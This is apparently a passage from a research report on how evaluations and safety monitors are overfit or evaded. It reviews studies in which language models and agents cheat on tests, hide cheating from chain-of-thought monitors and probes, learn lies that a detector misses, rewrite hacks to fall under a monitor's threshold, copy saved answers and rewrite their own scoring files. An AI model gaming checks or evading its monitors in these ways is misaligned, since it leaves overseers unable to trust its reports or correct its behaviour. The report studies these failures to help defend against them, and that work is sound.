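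Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked this for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two of the most heavily used collections of labelled photographs. They followed the original procedures to build new test sets of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, and ran a wide range of existing models on them. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

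The pattern of the losses is evidence against overfitting as the explanation. Overfitting should have hurt later models the most, because they came after more rounds of tuning on the old images. But the best CIFAR-10 model fell only from 98.4% to 95.5%, while random features, a method that predates the neural networks now dominant in image recognition, fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. The ranking of the models hardly changed, and each point gained on the old ImageNet images corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest of their candidate images, ImageNet accuracy returned almost to its original level.

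A new collection of photographs can never match the old one exactly. Kaggle competitions avoid this problem because the organisers usually split one test set at random. Competitors see their scores on the public part throughout the contest, but the private part decides the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores across 120 competitions, the largest of which had 35,247 submissions, and found little sign of substantial overfitting. In one contest with 24,532 submissions and about 60,000 public test cases, the top tenth of entries did about 1 percentage point worse on the private part than on the public part.

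Five of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy had clearly larger gaps. Their test sets were very small, or the organisers hadn't split them randomly. One had only 90 public cases. Another had about 4,000 brain recordings, but from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggested 10,000 cases as a reasonable minimum for protection against adaptive overfitting, which is 50 times as many as the shop has.

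Automated searches have shown mixed but mostly mild overfitting to validation data. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) reanalysed searches over the settings of machine-learning methods, such as how quickly a model learns. In about 60% of runs, the search never chose settings that did better on the validation data but worse on new data. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, had agents based on Anthropic's Claude develop models for eight datasets, with validation sets of at least 5,000 cases. Results on validation and held-out data stayed close, even over up to several hundred rounds.

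Bertran and colleagues then gave the agents the individual validation cases and told them to maximise the validation score at all costs. For some tasks they also made the validation sets smaller or added wrong labels. At 38 of the 102 points where the validation score reached a new best, it was now more than 10% better than the held-out score, often because the agent had trained on the validation cases. An engineer who reads every flagged transcript and is told to reduce the number of flags to zero has similar access and a similar target, though most engineers also want the agent to work.

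Test questions can also leak into a model's training data, which inflates scores even without repeated testing. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that some models can reproduce complete questions and answers from public benchmarks. Engineers create a small version of this problem when they paste flagged sessions into a prompt as examples and then retest on those sessions.

### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

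Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks language models by public vote. A user types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. New requests and votes keep arriving, so there is no fixed test set to overfit.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies had tested many private variants on the site and published only their preferred variant's score. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. To measure the effect of chance alone, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice. It scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. Several members of the team worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

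In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena disputed the size of the effect, pointing out that the margins of error for the two identical entries overlap. This is correct, but a company that can publish the higher of two noisy scores still benefits from the noise. LMArena estimated the advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and expected it to disappear as new votes came in. It also promised that if more than ten variants had been tested at once, it would mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived.

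Singh and colleagues had simulated a much larger advantage. *Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned technical reply, objects that the simulation's result depends on the assumed spread of the variants' scores. The reply also separates luck from real differences between variants. Helping a company find its best variant is a legitimate use of a benchmark, and new votes will remove the effect of luck.

Fresh votes work well against the winner's curse, but they come from the same kind of voters, so they can't correct for a model that suits those voters' tastes without being better in other ways. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, the organisers said that the Llama 4 variant on the leaderboard was customised for human preference and that Meta should have made that clearer.

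Singh and colleagues also trained models on varying amounts of data from the site. Raising the share of this data from zero to 70% increased a model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related set of test questions, from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as the judge, so the result may not carry over to human votes. Even if it does not, the large gain on ArenaHard came with limited benefit on other tasks.

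### Whether the good record applies to rare harms

The benchmark studies are reassuring about repeated testing in general, but several of the reasons for their good results are weaker or absent when a monitor guards against rare harms.

The most obvious difference is the size of the test sets. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) reports that machine-learning test sets usually hold at least 10,000 cases. The shop has about 20 harmful sessions a week, so collecting 200 takes ten weeks even if staff find every one, and collecting 10,000 would take almost ten years. If a few persistent customers account for most of the harmful sessions, the effective sample size is even smaller, as with the brain recordings from seven people.

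Testing on ordinary sessions doesn't solve this. Suppose staff read 10,000 sessions replayed with the final version and find no unauthorised payments. If they had received no earlier feedback from those sessions, they could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 0.03%. After 20 verdicts on the same sessions, the counting argument supports only a limit of 0.17%, close to the 0.2% the shop started with. An error of 1 percentage point, which hardly matters in a Kaggle contest, is five times that starting rate.

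Another explanation for the good record is that competing models tend to make the same predictions, so a thousand submissions may amount to far fewer distinct attempts. This probably applies to the refund agent too, since most edits change only a small part of its behaviour. But engineers aim their edits at the conversations that raised flags, which make up the test set, so the versions may differ most on the cases the shop measures.

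Successful machine-learning methods are also easy to describe. Bertran and colleagues summarised each agent's best method in at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) and gave the summary to a new agent that had never seen the validation data. The new agent matched or came within 5% of the original at 38 of 41 points. A method that short can't contain much information about particular test cases. The instruction "Use the delivery date from the order tool" is equally short, but a prompt that has gained a new exception after every flag for two months is longer and can contain much more information about particular cases.

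Researchers may also respond mainly to clear improvements over the previous best and ignore small differences that could be luck. In Bertran and colleagues' experiments, agents that learned only whether a model had set a new record did as well as agents that saw the full score, and their validation and held-out results differed by at most 1.9 points. A team that treats every flag as a fault to fix loses some of this protection against overfitting. Tests with many possible answers are also harder to exploit by guessing, but a monitor only flags a session or doesn't, while ImageNet has 1,000 categories.

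The most important difference is that a refund agent helps write the transcript its monitor judges, whereas the label on a photograph in an image test stays the same whatever the model does. A change in the agent's wording can therefore change the verdict while the payment stays the same. The ImageNet and Kaggle studies compared old cases with new ones under the same scoring rules, so the small gaps they found don't show how often engineers end up exploiting a monitor's blind spots.

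## What happens when a model is trained against its monitor

An engineer editing a prompt may try a handful of versions before the monitor stops flagging the output, whereas reinforcement learning tries thousands of answers. The model writes the answers, an algorithm scores them, and small changes to the model's weights make high-scoring answers more likely. If the score includes a monitor's verdict, the model gradually learns to write text that the monitor is less likely to flag. Laboratory studies can show what happens to the behaviour itself, because researchers build tasks in which they can check it without the monitor.

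### How a flag becomes a penalty

Many of these studies concern reward hacking, which means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. A model that earns a reward when its code passes a test may learn to satisfy that one test with code that does nothing useful. To discourage this, a developer can subtract a penalty:

training reward = task reward − λ × monitor score

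The number λ sets how much weight the monitor gets. Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same problem, and GRPO compares each answer's reward with the group's average. It then makes answers above the average more likely and those below it less likely.

Like the shop's weekly flag count, the penalty doesn't show why a monitor's score has fallen. If 60% of answers involve cheating and a monitor catches 90% of those, it flags 54% of all answers, ignoring false alarms. That share drops to 5.4% whether cheating falls to 6% of answers or the catch rate falls to 9%.

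The catch rate can fall because training changes the evidence the monitor reads, which is often the model's chain of thought (the reasoning text it writes before it answers). Researchers call such a change obfuscation if it makes misbehaviour harder to recognise. On hard problems the task reward favours obfuscation, because a model that can't solve the problem honestly can keep the reward only by cheating unnoticed.

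The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that optimizing against a detector of bad thoughts produces partly better thoughts and partly bad thoughts that are harder to detect. The essay *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* replies that ordinary training already rewards answers for looking good to a human or AI judge, and that this has worked fairly well so far. If both are right, the useful question is when each effect is stronger.

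### One monitor score, very different models

In March 2025, researchers at OpenAI found that penalising a model for suspicious reasoning could remove the visible evidence of cheating faster than the cheating itself. Zhou and Tao (2026) cite that result in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* and ask whether a monitor score close to zero after training means the model has stopped cheating.

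The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on 400 short programming problems. For each problem, the model could see one test and was rewarded if its code passed. Two other tests, not used in training, checked whether the code worked. The model usually cheated by writing code that fit only the visible test. Without a monitor, 98% of its final answers were cheats, and none passed all three tests.

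Two of the three monitors measured how early in its reasoning the model settled on an answer, since a model that copies a known result can have it from the start. They cut the reasoning short, had the model answer from there, and checked how often that answer matched its final one. One monitor, SCL, did this at five points in the reasoning, and the other, Cut, did it only once, a quarter of the way through. The third monitor was a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity instead of its text.

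All three monitors first passed a check on 256 answers from a model trained without a monitor. Given one cheating and one honest answer, they scored the cheating one higher 73% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A fourth monitor, a language model acting as judge, did so 51% of the time, so Zhou and Tao did not train against it.

They then ran the training three times with each monitor, changing only the random seed.

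| Monitor used in training | Run | Typical monitor score at the end | Answers that cheat | Answers that pass all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | – | 98% | 0% |
| Probe | 1 | near 0 | 95% | 1% |
| Probe | 2 | near 0 | 97% | 1% |
| Probe | 3 | near 0 | 96% | 1% |
| SCL | 1 | 0 | 16% | 42% |
| SCL | 2 | 0 | 94% | 1% |
| SCL | 3 | 0 | 88% | 3% |
| Cut | 1 | 0 | 93% | 1% |
| Cut | 2 | 0 | 13% | 31% |
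| Cut | 3 | 0 | 9% | 34% |

The median score was exactly zero in all six SCL and Cut runs, but the share of cheating answers ranged from 9% to 94%. A developer who accepted every run with a zero median would have accepted all six, including three in which the model cheated almost all the time. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and passing this test gives no evidence about whether the model cheats. Average scores were no better at identifying cheating. Among the three Cut runs, the one with the most cheating had the lowest average, 0.02, while the other two had averages of 0.13 and 0.15.

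Both monitors measured when the model settled on its answer, which is only indirectly related to cheating. In the runs that ended in cheating, training had made the model settle on its answer later, but it still cheated. Honest answers could also score near zero, perhaps because the monitors counted only exact matches. A working program can be written in many ways, so a second attempt rarely reproduces the first word for word.

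The form of the penalty also made a low score easy to reach. Zhou and Tao penalised an answer only if it scored above its group's average, so a group of eight answers with the same score received no penalty, whether the score was high or low. They acknowledge this, and point out that it doesn't explain why some runs with a score of zero kept much honest work and others kept almost none.

### A probe that read the wrong place

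A simpler explanation for the probe's near-zero scores is that it read the model's internal activity at a different point during training than in the preliminary check. In the check, Zhou and Tao read the activity at the end of the model's code. During training, the software first added a fixed question about whether the model had responded truthfully and a fixed reply of yes, and the probe read the activity after that reply. Its score there was about one in a billion from the first recorded step to the last.

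Since the score was at its floor before training could have affected it, the model didn't need to learn to evade the probe. In effect it trained without a monitor, and it cheated about as much as the model that had none. A shop could make a similar mistake if an update moved the payment record to a new field in its logs and the monitor kept reading the old one. The monitor would stop raising flags that day, and the engineers might credit another change they had made at the same time.

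These runs show that the same low score can accompany good or bad outcomes, but there are too few runs to estimate how often each occurs. Even if one monitor had kept cheating low in all three of its runs and another in none of its three, chance alone would produce a split that extreme one time in ten. The better runs may also have failed with more training. Training stopped after 120 steps, and one SCL run did not start cheating constantly until step 96.

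The training also left the model almost free to drift from its starting point. Developers often restrain this drift with a second penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's outputs differ from those of the original:

training reward = reward − β × KL divergence from the original model

Zhou and Tao set β, which controls the strength of the restraint known as regularisation, at 0.0001. Cheating and evasion had been common at that level in earlier experiments with the same kind of task. Zhou and Tao's results therefore describe an unfavourable setting, and stronger regularisation might have changed them.

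### When the reasoning stops matching the answer

Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) tried to predict when it is safe to reward a model for its reasoning. According to Zhou and Tao, they sort cases by whether the reward for reasoning and the reward for outcomes are aligned, unrelated or in conflict. Suppose the shop's agent were trained for customer satisfaction, and late refunds pleased customers. A penalty for reasoning about breaking the refund policy would conflict with that reward, and the agent could satisfy both by paying late refunds without mentioning the policy in its reasoning. A reward for short sentences would be roughly unrelated to the refunds. Kaufmann and colleagues found that when the two rewards conflict, the unwanted behaviour can persist while the model stops mentioning it.

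It might seem that a developer could avoid the problem by never rewarding or penalising the reasoning. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, found that this is not enough. They start from a limit on what any monitor can learn from reasoning text. Let X be the prompt, Z the reasoning and Y the fact to be detected, such as whether the answer cheats. The mutual information I(Y; Z | X) measures how much the reasoning reveals about Y to someone who already knows the prompt. If δ is the accuracy that the best possible monitor gains from reading the reasoning as well as the prompt, then:

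0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(Y; Z | X))

With 0.02 units of information, reading the reasoning can add at most 20 percentage points of accuracy, and with none it adds nothing, however capable the monitor is. Informative reasoning is necessary for this kind of monitoring but not sufficient, because a reader may learn a lot about the answer from the reasoning and still learn little about whether the answer cheats.

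Anwar and colleagues trained models with about 7 billion weights on three tasks with flawed scoring. In a programming task, the reward depended on two visible tests and ignored a third. In a mathematics task, any negative number counted as correct. In the third task, the model translated mathematical statements into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and earned the reward if the translation compiled, even if its meaning differed from the original. A monitor read the prompt and the model's reasoning and judged whether the model was cheating.

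On the mathematics and Lean tasks, the monitor's accuracy fell sharply even when its verdicts had no effect on the reward. The models wrote what looked like genuine working, then gave an answer that exploited a flaw in the reward. One likely reason is that when any negative number earns full marks, the reward no longer requires the answer to follow from the reasoning.

When Anwar and colleagues rewarded the models for satisfying the monitor, the monitor's accuracy fell further on all three tasks. On the programming task, cheating declined for about the first 400 of 1,500 steps, then returned as the model learned to evade the monitor. The intervention would have looked successful to a developer who stopped at step 400. Over the full training run, the monitor reward still slowed the growth of cheating compared with the task reward alone.

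The reasoning also remained easy to read. A separate judge model rated its clarity at least 3.9 out of 4 in every condition. On two of the tasks, the judge found the reasoning more complete after training with the monitor reward, even though the monitor had become less accurate. Clear and thorough reasoning is therefore weak evidence that a monitor can rely on it.

Anwar and colleagues' remedy was a further reward for answers that depend on their own reasoning. For each problem, the model wrote 16 pieces of reasoning with 16 answers, and the reward for an answer rose with:

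log P(answer | its own reasoning) − log (average of P(answer | reasoning) over all 16)

The difference is large only when an answer is much more likely after its own reasoning than after the others. With this reward added, the model stopped cheating on the programming task and never started cheating on the mathematics task, even though it was still being trained against the monitor. On the Lean task it cheated less but didn't stop. The method needs no examples of cheating, so it is useful when nobody knows in advance what the misbehaviour will look like.

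This reward is also a proxy, and a model could raise it by writing the answer into its reasoning. In a test with a much larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, Anwar and colleagues told the model in its prompt that the evaluator preferred reasoning that let it predict the answer. The share of reasoning texts that contained the answer at least twice rose from 4% to 55%. However, the reward rose little, and a judge labelled only about 1% of the texts as deliberate attempts to game it.

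Mitrani Hadida and colleagues (2026) found that supervising only a model's outputs can make its reasoning less revealing, even on tasks outside the training. OpenAI's paper *Monitoring Monitorability* adds that penalties for long reasoning may have a similar effect, because they encourage models to leave things out. A deployer doesn't control this training, so if the shop's monitor reads the agent's reasoning, its catch rate could fall when the shop switches to a newer model, before any engineer has edited a prompt.

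### When training against a detector produces honesty

Training against a monitor can also work as intended. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, trained models on 65,000 conversations, each with a truthful and a deceptive reply. In one example, an entertainment app has recommended unsuitable material to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful reply reports the incident and the deceptive one denies it.

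Cundy and Gleave simulated reviewers who preferred a lie to the truth unless a lie detector caught it. They built the detector from 5% of the conversations, and it read a model's internal activity. An undetected lie was worth 2 points, the truth 1, and a detected lie −1. The reviewers preferred the reply worth more points, and the models learned from those preferences, which were the only way the detector affected training.

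If the detector catches a share t of lies and the model lies without regard to the detector, a lie earns on average:

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

The average score for lying falls below the 1 point for truth once the detector catches more than a third of lies, so with a detector that catches 57%, honesty should score higher. Yet a model trained with GRPO and a 57% detector lied in 93% of its answers. GRPO has the model write many replies to each question and reinforces the ones that score well, which helped the model find the kinds of lie that the detector missed. The 57% catch rate was measured on existing lies and didn't apply to the lies that training reinforced.

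With a detector that caught 95% of lies, the same method produced a model that lied only 8% of the time. Lying rose abruptly as the detector got weaker, and below a catch rate of roughly 70% to 75%, more than 85% of answers were lies.

The other training method that Cundy and Gleave tried, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses a fixed set of paired replies, so the model doesn't write new ones during training. Models trained this way lied less than 25% of the time with realistic detectors, and the rate rose only gradually as the detector became weaker. With less chance to explore, the models learned the reviewers' general preference for lies but mostly failed to tailor their lies to the detector.

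Regularisation mattered too. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a low weight on the KL penalty led to undetected lies in about 90% of answers, and lying fell towards zero as the weight increased. This was because the penalty kept the model close to the original, which was already fairly honest. If the original had been deceptive, the same penalty would presumably have helped to preserve the deception.

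Most of the deceptive model's lies still scored well above truthful answers, though just under the detector's threshold. A lower threshold would have caught many of them but would also have caused more false alarms. If a monitor reports only flags, its users can't see that scores have started to cluster just below the threshold.

Cundy and Gleave recommend detectors that catch over 90% of lies, training methods that limit exploration, strong regularisation and a separate monitor that plays no part in training. The 90% figure comes from one dataset and small models, and they expect the threshold to vary. They also warn that larger models may learn to evade a detector from fewer missed lies, and that developers of reasoning models increasingly use weak regularisation or almost none.

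*The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque and colleagues, 2026) is a later study from the same organisation, FAR.AI. Zhou and Tao report that it varied both the KL penalty and the detector penalty on a programming task, and found that training produced honest models when both were high enough. They adapted their task from this study but used weak regularisation, so the two sets of results are compatible. The outcome depends on the monitor's accuracy on old cases, but also on the size of the detector penalty, the model's freedom to explore and how far training may move the model.

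Human engineers have some control over similar factors. Making small edits to a configuration with a good record resembles strong regularisation, and trying hundreds of rewordings resembles exploration. These are analogies, because none of these experiments involved people editing prompts.

### Penalising flagged answers or discarding them

A developer can also use a monitor during training without penalising anything, by discarding the answers it flags and training on the rest. In a public benchmark on Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, penalties usually did better than this filtering. MacDermott's comparison between discarding failures and training them away might suggest the opposite, because filtering is close to selection.

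The model solved programming puzzles, but it could also pass by replacing the function that tested its code. Before training, it did or attempted this in 0.09% of answers. After training without a monitor, it cheated on about 79% of the evaluation problems. The researchers then tested penalties and discarding with several monitors, running each combination three times.

With a perfect monitor, both approaches nearly eliminated cheating, leaving about 0% when flagged answers were penalised and 0.9% when they were discarded. With imperfect monitors, most runs either stayed almost free of cheating or ended with a great deal of it. Across all the monitors, cheating rose above 20% in four runs that discarded flagged answers and in one that penalised them. A language-model judge that was right only about half the time still protected against cheating when its flags carried a penalty, because it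 caught most of the cheating, but two of the three runs that discarded the answers it flagged ended in cheating. Weak monitors also flagged honest work, and the models learned to program less well. This effect was somewhat stronger with penalties than with discarding.

MacDermott's developer discards a failed model and starts again with a new idea, so the failed model doesn't affect the next one. In the benchmark, the developer discards individual answers and keeps training the same model on the rest, so every missed cheat makes further cheating more likely. In one run the monitor came to discard more than half of the answers, and the cheats it missed made up a growing share of the model's training data. Even the perfect monitor let related behaviour through, because it kept answers that tried to replace the test if they also solved the puzzle.

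Much the same happens when an engineer drops a flagged prompt but builds the next one from earlier prompts that passed, because anything the monitor missed in those prompts carries over into the new one.

The one penalty run that ended badly shows how large a penalty has to be. An answer earned 0.5 points for correct formatting and another 3 for passing, and the penalty for a flag was also 3. With a monitor that was right 90% of the time, cheating earned on average:

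0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

An honest attempt that failed earned 0.5, so cheating still earned more on average on any problem the model couldn't solve. Ignoring false alarms, the penalty would have had to exceed 3/0.9, or about 3.3 points, to remove that advantage. If the monitor caught only 70% of cheating, the penalty would have to exceed 4.3 points, and each false alarm would then penalize honest work more heavily.

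In the runs that ended in cheating, the monitors' accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points between the start and end of training. There were too few such runs to be sure that evasion caused the drop. The benchmark measured cheating independently of the monitors, so the reductions in cheating it found are real. It did not test whether a monitor used in training can still be trusted afterwards to detect other kinds of misbehaviour.

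### Accidental training on reasoning text

Some developers have decided not to train on reasoning text but then done so by mistake. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to its report on Claude Opus 4.5 to clarify that it had continued to avoid training on the model's chain of thought. In an April 2026 risk update on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given the code that assigns rewards access to the reasoning text in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. The error affected tasks in graphical interfaces, office work and a few scientific and technical subjects, and it had also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic doesn't know how much the error changed the models' reasoning, but thinks it may have somewhat affected their ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets.

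This was not the first such exposure. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes two others. One, in Claude Opus 4, seems to have come from unclear priorities about whether to avoid training against the chain of thought at all. The other was a separate error in Opus 4.6 that affected fewer than one sample in 10,000, mostly near the end of training.

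Redwood Research thinks that inspecting 100 random samples of what the reward code received would probably have exposed the larger error. If 8% of samples contain reasoning text, the chance that 100 random samples include at least one is 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or more than 99.9%. For an error in one sample out of 10,000, the chance is only about 1%. Redwood Research also suggests an automated test that changes only the reasoning in a sample and checks whether the reward changes.

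OpenAI reported in May 2026 that it had made a similar mistake, accidentally letting the language models that graded answers during training read the reasoning of several models. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examined the company's evidence that little harm had resulted. Access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the grades, and a general measure of how well monitors could read the models stayed about the same during the affected training. The reviewer concluded that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the mistake had raised.

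The remaining concern is about rare behaviour. The affected grader had scored 1.5% of the training episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking. If the model mentioned a dangerous goal in one in 1,000 of those, and the grader marked it down each time, that would affect about 15 in every million training episodes. This is far too few to move an average, but in a very large training run it might be enough to teach the model not to mention the goal. The reviewer thought it plausible but unlikely, with a probability of perhaps 3%, that the training had suppressed concerning statements of this kind.

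Redwood Research doubts that these accidents are the main reason models leave things out of their reasoning. Ordinary training on outputs may matter more, and so may training new models on text from older ones.

Anthropic says it doesn't train directly against its audits or the monitors it uses in training and deployment. But its staff do act on the findings, which shapes later training indirectly. For example, after early internal use of Mythos Preview, the company added training tasks that penalise the model for gaining access it shouldn't have. It says it looks for the root cause of a problem before choosing a fix, and that it developed these tasks without repeatedly testing them against its evaluations.

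Anthropic also tested how well its training monitor detects reward hacks rewritten to evade it. It took transcripts of hacks that the monitor reliably caught and had Mythos Preview rewrite them to be less detectable. After a single attempt, the monitor still detected every type of hack often enough to report a severe problem. In a second version, the model had up to ten rounds of five variants each and could read the monitor's reasoning between rounds. About 40% of the hacks then fell below the threshold for a severe problem. Anthropic considers the second version unrealistically hard because it doesn't train models against this monitor. But the rewriting didn't change any weights either, and an engineer who reads a monitor's explanation and edits a prompt in response gets the same kind of feedback.

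## What prompt and scaffold search does without changing the model

Software can edit an agent in the same ways that engineers do by hand. In automated prompt search, a language model called the optimizer rewrites another model's instructions, and a program runs each version, scores it and keeps the best. Scaffold search extends this to the tools, permissions and code around the model. Neither method changes the model's weights, so these searches are the closest experimental stand-in for a team that edits an agent until its monitor stops flagging it.

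### The search loop and the engineer's loop

*HarnessFlow* (2026) sets out a typical version of the loop. The model m stays fixed, and the search looks for a scaffold h, here including the prompt and tools, with a high average score:

s(h) = average over tasks of r(result of running m with h)

Here, r is the score for one task. The optimizer has a fixed number of attempts. In each attempt, it picks an earlier scaffold, reads the scores and records of past runs, and proposes a revision. When the attempts run out, the search returns the scaffold with the highest score on a set of validation tasks. If the refund shop automated its own loop, r might be 1 for an unflagged session and 0 for a flagged one.

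Optimizers usually receive more than a numerical score. *GEPA* (2025), which introduced a prompt optimizer of the same name, argues that a language model can learn more from the written record of a run, including its reasoning, tool calls and error messages, than from a single score.

The two loops differ most in who decides to keep an edit. An engineer at the shop knows that customers should get the refunds they are owed and no others, and can reject a version that got a perfect score in an absurd way. An optimizer has only its instructions, the scores and the records, and it usually has to keep the version that scores highest. Search experiments can therefore show which edits a score rewards, but not how often people would release them.

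### Higher scores for the wrong reasons

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running such searches in production, on contract analysis, legal compliance review and code quality ratings. A language model was the judge in much of this work, and several searches raised a score without improving anything.

In an early prototype, the search was meant to improve the judge itself. The judge rated software from 1 to 5, and its ratings differed from the reference ratings by 0.96 points on average. The optimizer replaced the whole scoring rubric with a placeholder. Without a rubric, the judge wrote prose that contained no ratings, and the program that read its output silently filled in a 3 each time. The average error fell to 0.92 because the original judge had given too many 4s and 5s, and a constant 3 is never more than 2 points off. The search chose the empty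 prompt as the winner. Wahi credits a human audit with catching this, although the paper also lists it in its log of automatic rejections.

The shop could make the same mistake if an edit changed the format of the agent's records and the monitor treated unreadable records as clean. The flags would stop with the first session after the edit.

Another search tailored an agent's wording to its judge. The agent had to explain why a contract clause was a problem, and the judge compared its explanation with a human reviewer's. The optimizer told the agent to begin every explanation with a stock passage full of terms the judge favoured. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent got no better at finding defects. None of Wahi's test suites is the right size to produce both percentages, so the two rates probably cover different sets of cases, and the exact size of the increase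 is uncertain. The edit closely resembles the shop's instruction to give a policy reason for every refund.

A third search made the agent worse. A bug in the software that imported human reviews had marked some bad contracts as good, including one that lacked tax clauses required by law. The agent correctly reported the missing clauses, but the judge counted this as an error, so the optimizer deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt. At the shop, a reviewer who dismissed valid flags could similarly lead engineers to delete a sound refund rule.

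Agents also cheated without help from the optimizer. Some with file access found saved results from earlier tests in their workspace and copied the expected answers, scoring 100% on 47 contract cases. When Wahi removed the files and the agent's tools, the score fell to 68.1%, or 32 cases. The cheating was discovered because one case had a faulty reference answer that no honest analysis would produce. The scaffold made this possible by granting file access, so a search that compared scaffolds by score would have favoured those that granted it.

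Wahi's searches also appear to have produced real improvements. On the largest suite, the pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points on the 81 cases the optimizer could learn from and by 10.5 points, or two cases, on the 19 it never saw. The same kind of judge scored both groups, so the result is evidence against memorisation but provides little evidence about whether the agent had learned to produce whatever the judge scores highly.

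Four rounds of changes to the code-quality judge's scoring instructions did not bring its scores closer to the reference ratings. Making the judge write its reasons before its score, with the rubric unchanged, raised the number of exact matches from 25 out of 54 at the start to 28.

Wahi is the study's only author, and nobody outside can rerun the tests because the systems are internal. The suites contain 9 to 100 cases, and most have fewer than 20. All the models come from one family, and each pass rate comes from a single run. Engineers rated only 15 of the 54 software directories, and a model tuned to agree with them rated the other 39. The incidents establish that these failures happen in commercial use, but Wahi warns against inferring how often.

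### How often optimizers bend the instructions

In *PrefPO*, Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026) tried to count such edits. They gave optimizers 148 requests that an older model, GPT-4o, did not reliably satisfy, each with requirements a program could check. The optimizers rewrote the requests to raise the pass rate. One changed "at least 50" sentences to "exactly 65", and others banned words the original request had allowed. Singhal and colleagues call this prompt hacking, because the new prompt helps the model pass the check by asking for something the user didn't want.

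A language-model judge flagged 86% of the prompts from TextGrad, an optimizer that revises text in response to written criticism. It flagged 37% of those from PrefPO, the team's own method, which compares two outputs at a time and revises the prompt behind the worse one. With an added instruction to make minimal changes, the share fell to 31%.

The judge also flagged 12.8% of the original, unoptimized requests. If that is its false-positive rate and it misses nothing, the true shares would be about 84%, 28% and 21%. Nobody checked its verdicts against human ones, and some of the edits are mild. For example, 65 sentences still satisfy a request for at least 50. The comparison between methods is more reliable than the rates. It suggests that small edits lead to less prompt hacking, though they may also make the final prompts less likely to pass every test. With the minimal-change instruction,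 75.7% of them passed all 20 test runs, compared with 82.4% without it, but this difference could be due to chance.

### When the search can rewrite the scaffold

Scaffold search can change an agent's abilities as well as its instructions. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent revise its own code over 80 rounds while the underlying models stayed frozen. Its success rate on one software-repair benchmark rose from 20% to 50%. In another experiment, the search tried to remove a fault, using scores from an automatic detector. One variant scored high by defeating the detector without fixing the fault. Variants defeated the detector more often when the search could see the checks.

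That case is close to the one deployers face, but it concerns a single fault. *Harmony Harness* (Yu, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) measured how well security improvements carry over to new tasks. Its agents filled in missing code in real software projects. One set of tests checked whether the code worked, and another attacked it with known exploits. Each search used 30 tasks, and Yu and colleagues then tested the resulting scaffold on 30 others, with types of crash that had not appeared in the search.

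| What the search tried to improve | Security gain on the search tasks (points) | Security gain on unfamiliar tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Working code only | +3.3 | −3.4 |
| Security only | +13.3 | +3.3 |
| Both | +16.6 | +3.3 |
| Both, merged into one score | +20.0 | 0 |
| Both, with Yu and colleagues' own method | +36.6 | +20.0 |

A gain of 3.3 points is one task out of 30, so the differences among the weaker methods mean little. The large gains on the search tasks still shrank on other tasks under every method, including Yu and colleagues' own. The merged-score search, which used Zhang and colleagues' system, produced scaffolds built on the assumption that every task contained the same type of memory error. That assumption was often correct for the 30 search tasks but rarely helped on others.

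In one variant of the search, the optimizer could read the raw error messages from the tests, and the search kept any version that didn't reduce the share of working programs. The tests scored every program as working and resistant to every exploit, on tasks where the original scaffold had achieved both only 47% of the time. Yu and colleagues inspected the programs and found that the code was not secure. The scores came from running the programs against actual exploits, so replacing a language-model judge with executable tests hadn't stopped insecure code from scoring perfectly.

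Yu and colleagues had protected the scoring files in that run. When they removed the protection, the agent rewrote the file that scored it and reported 100% on every measure. A deployer would run a similar risk if its agent, or the software that revises the agent, could change the monitor's settings.

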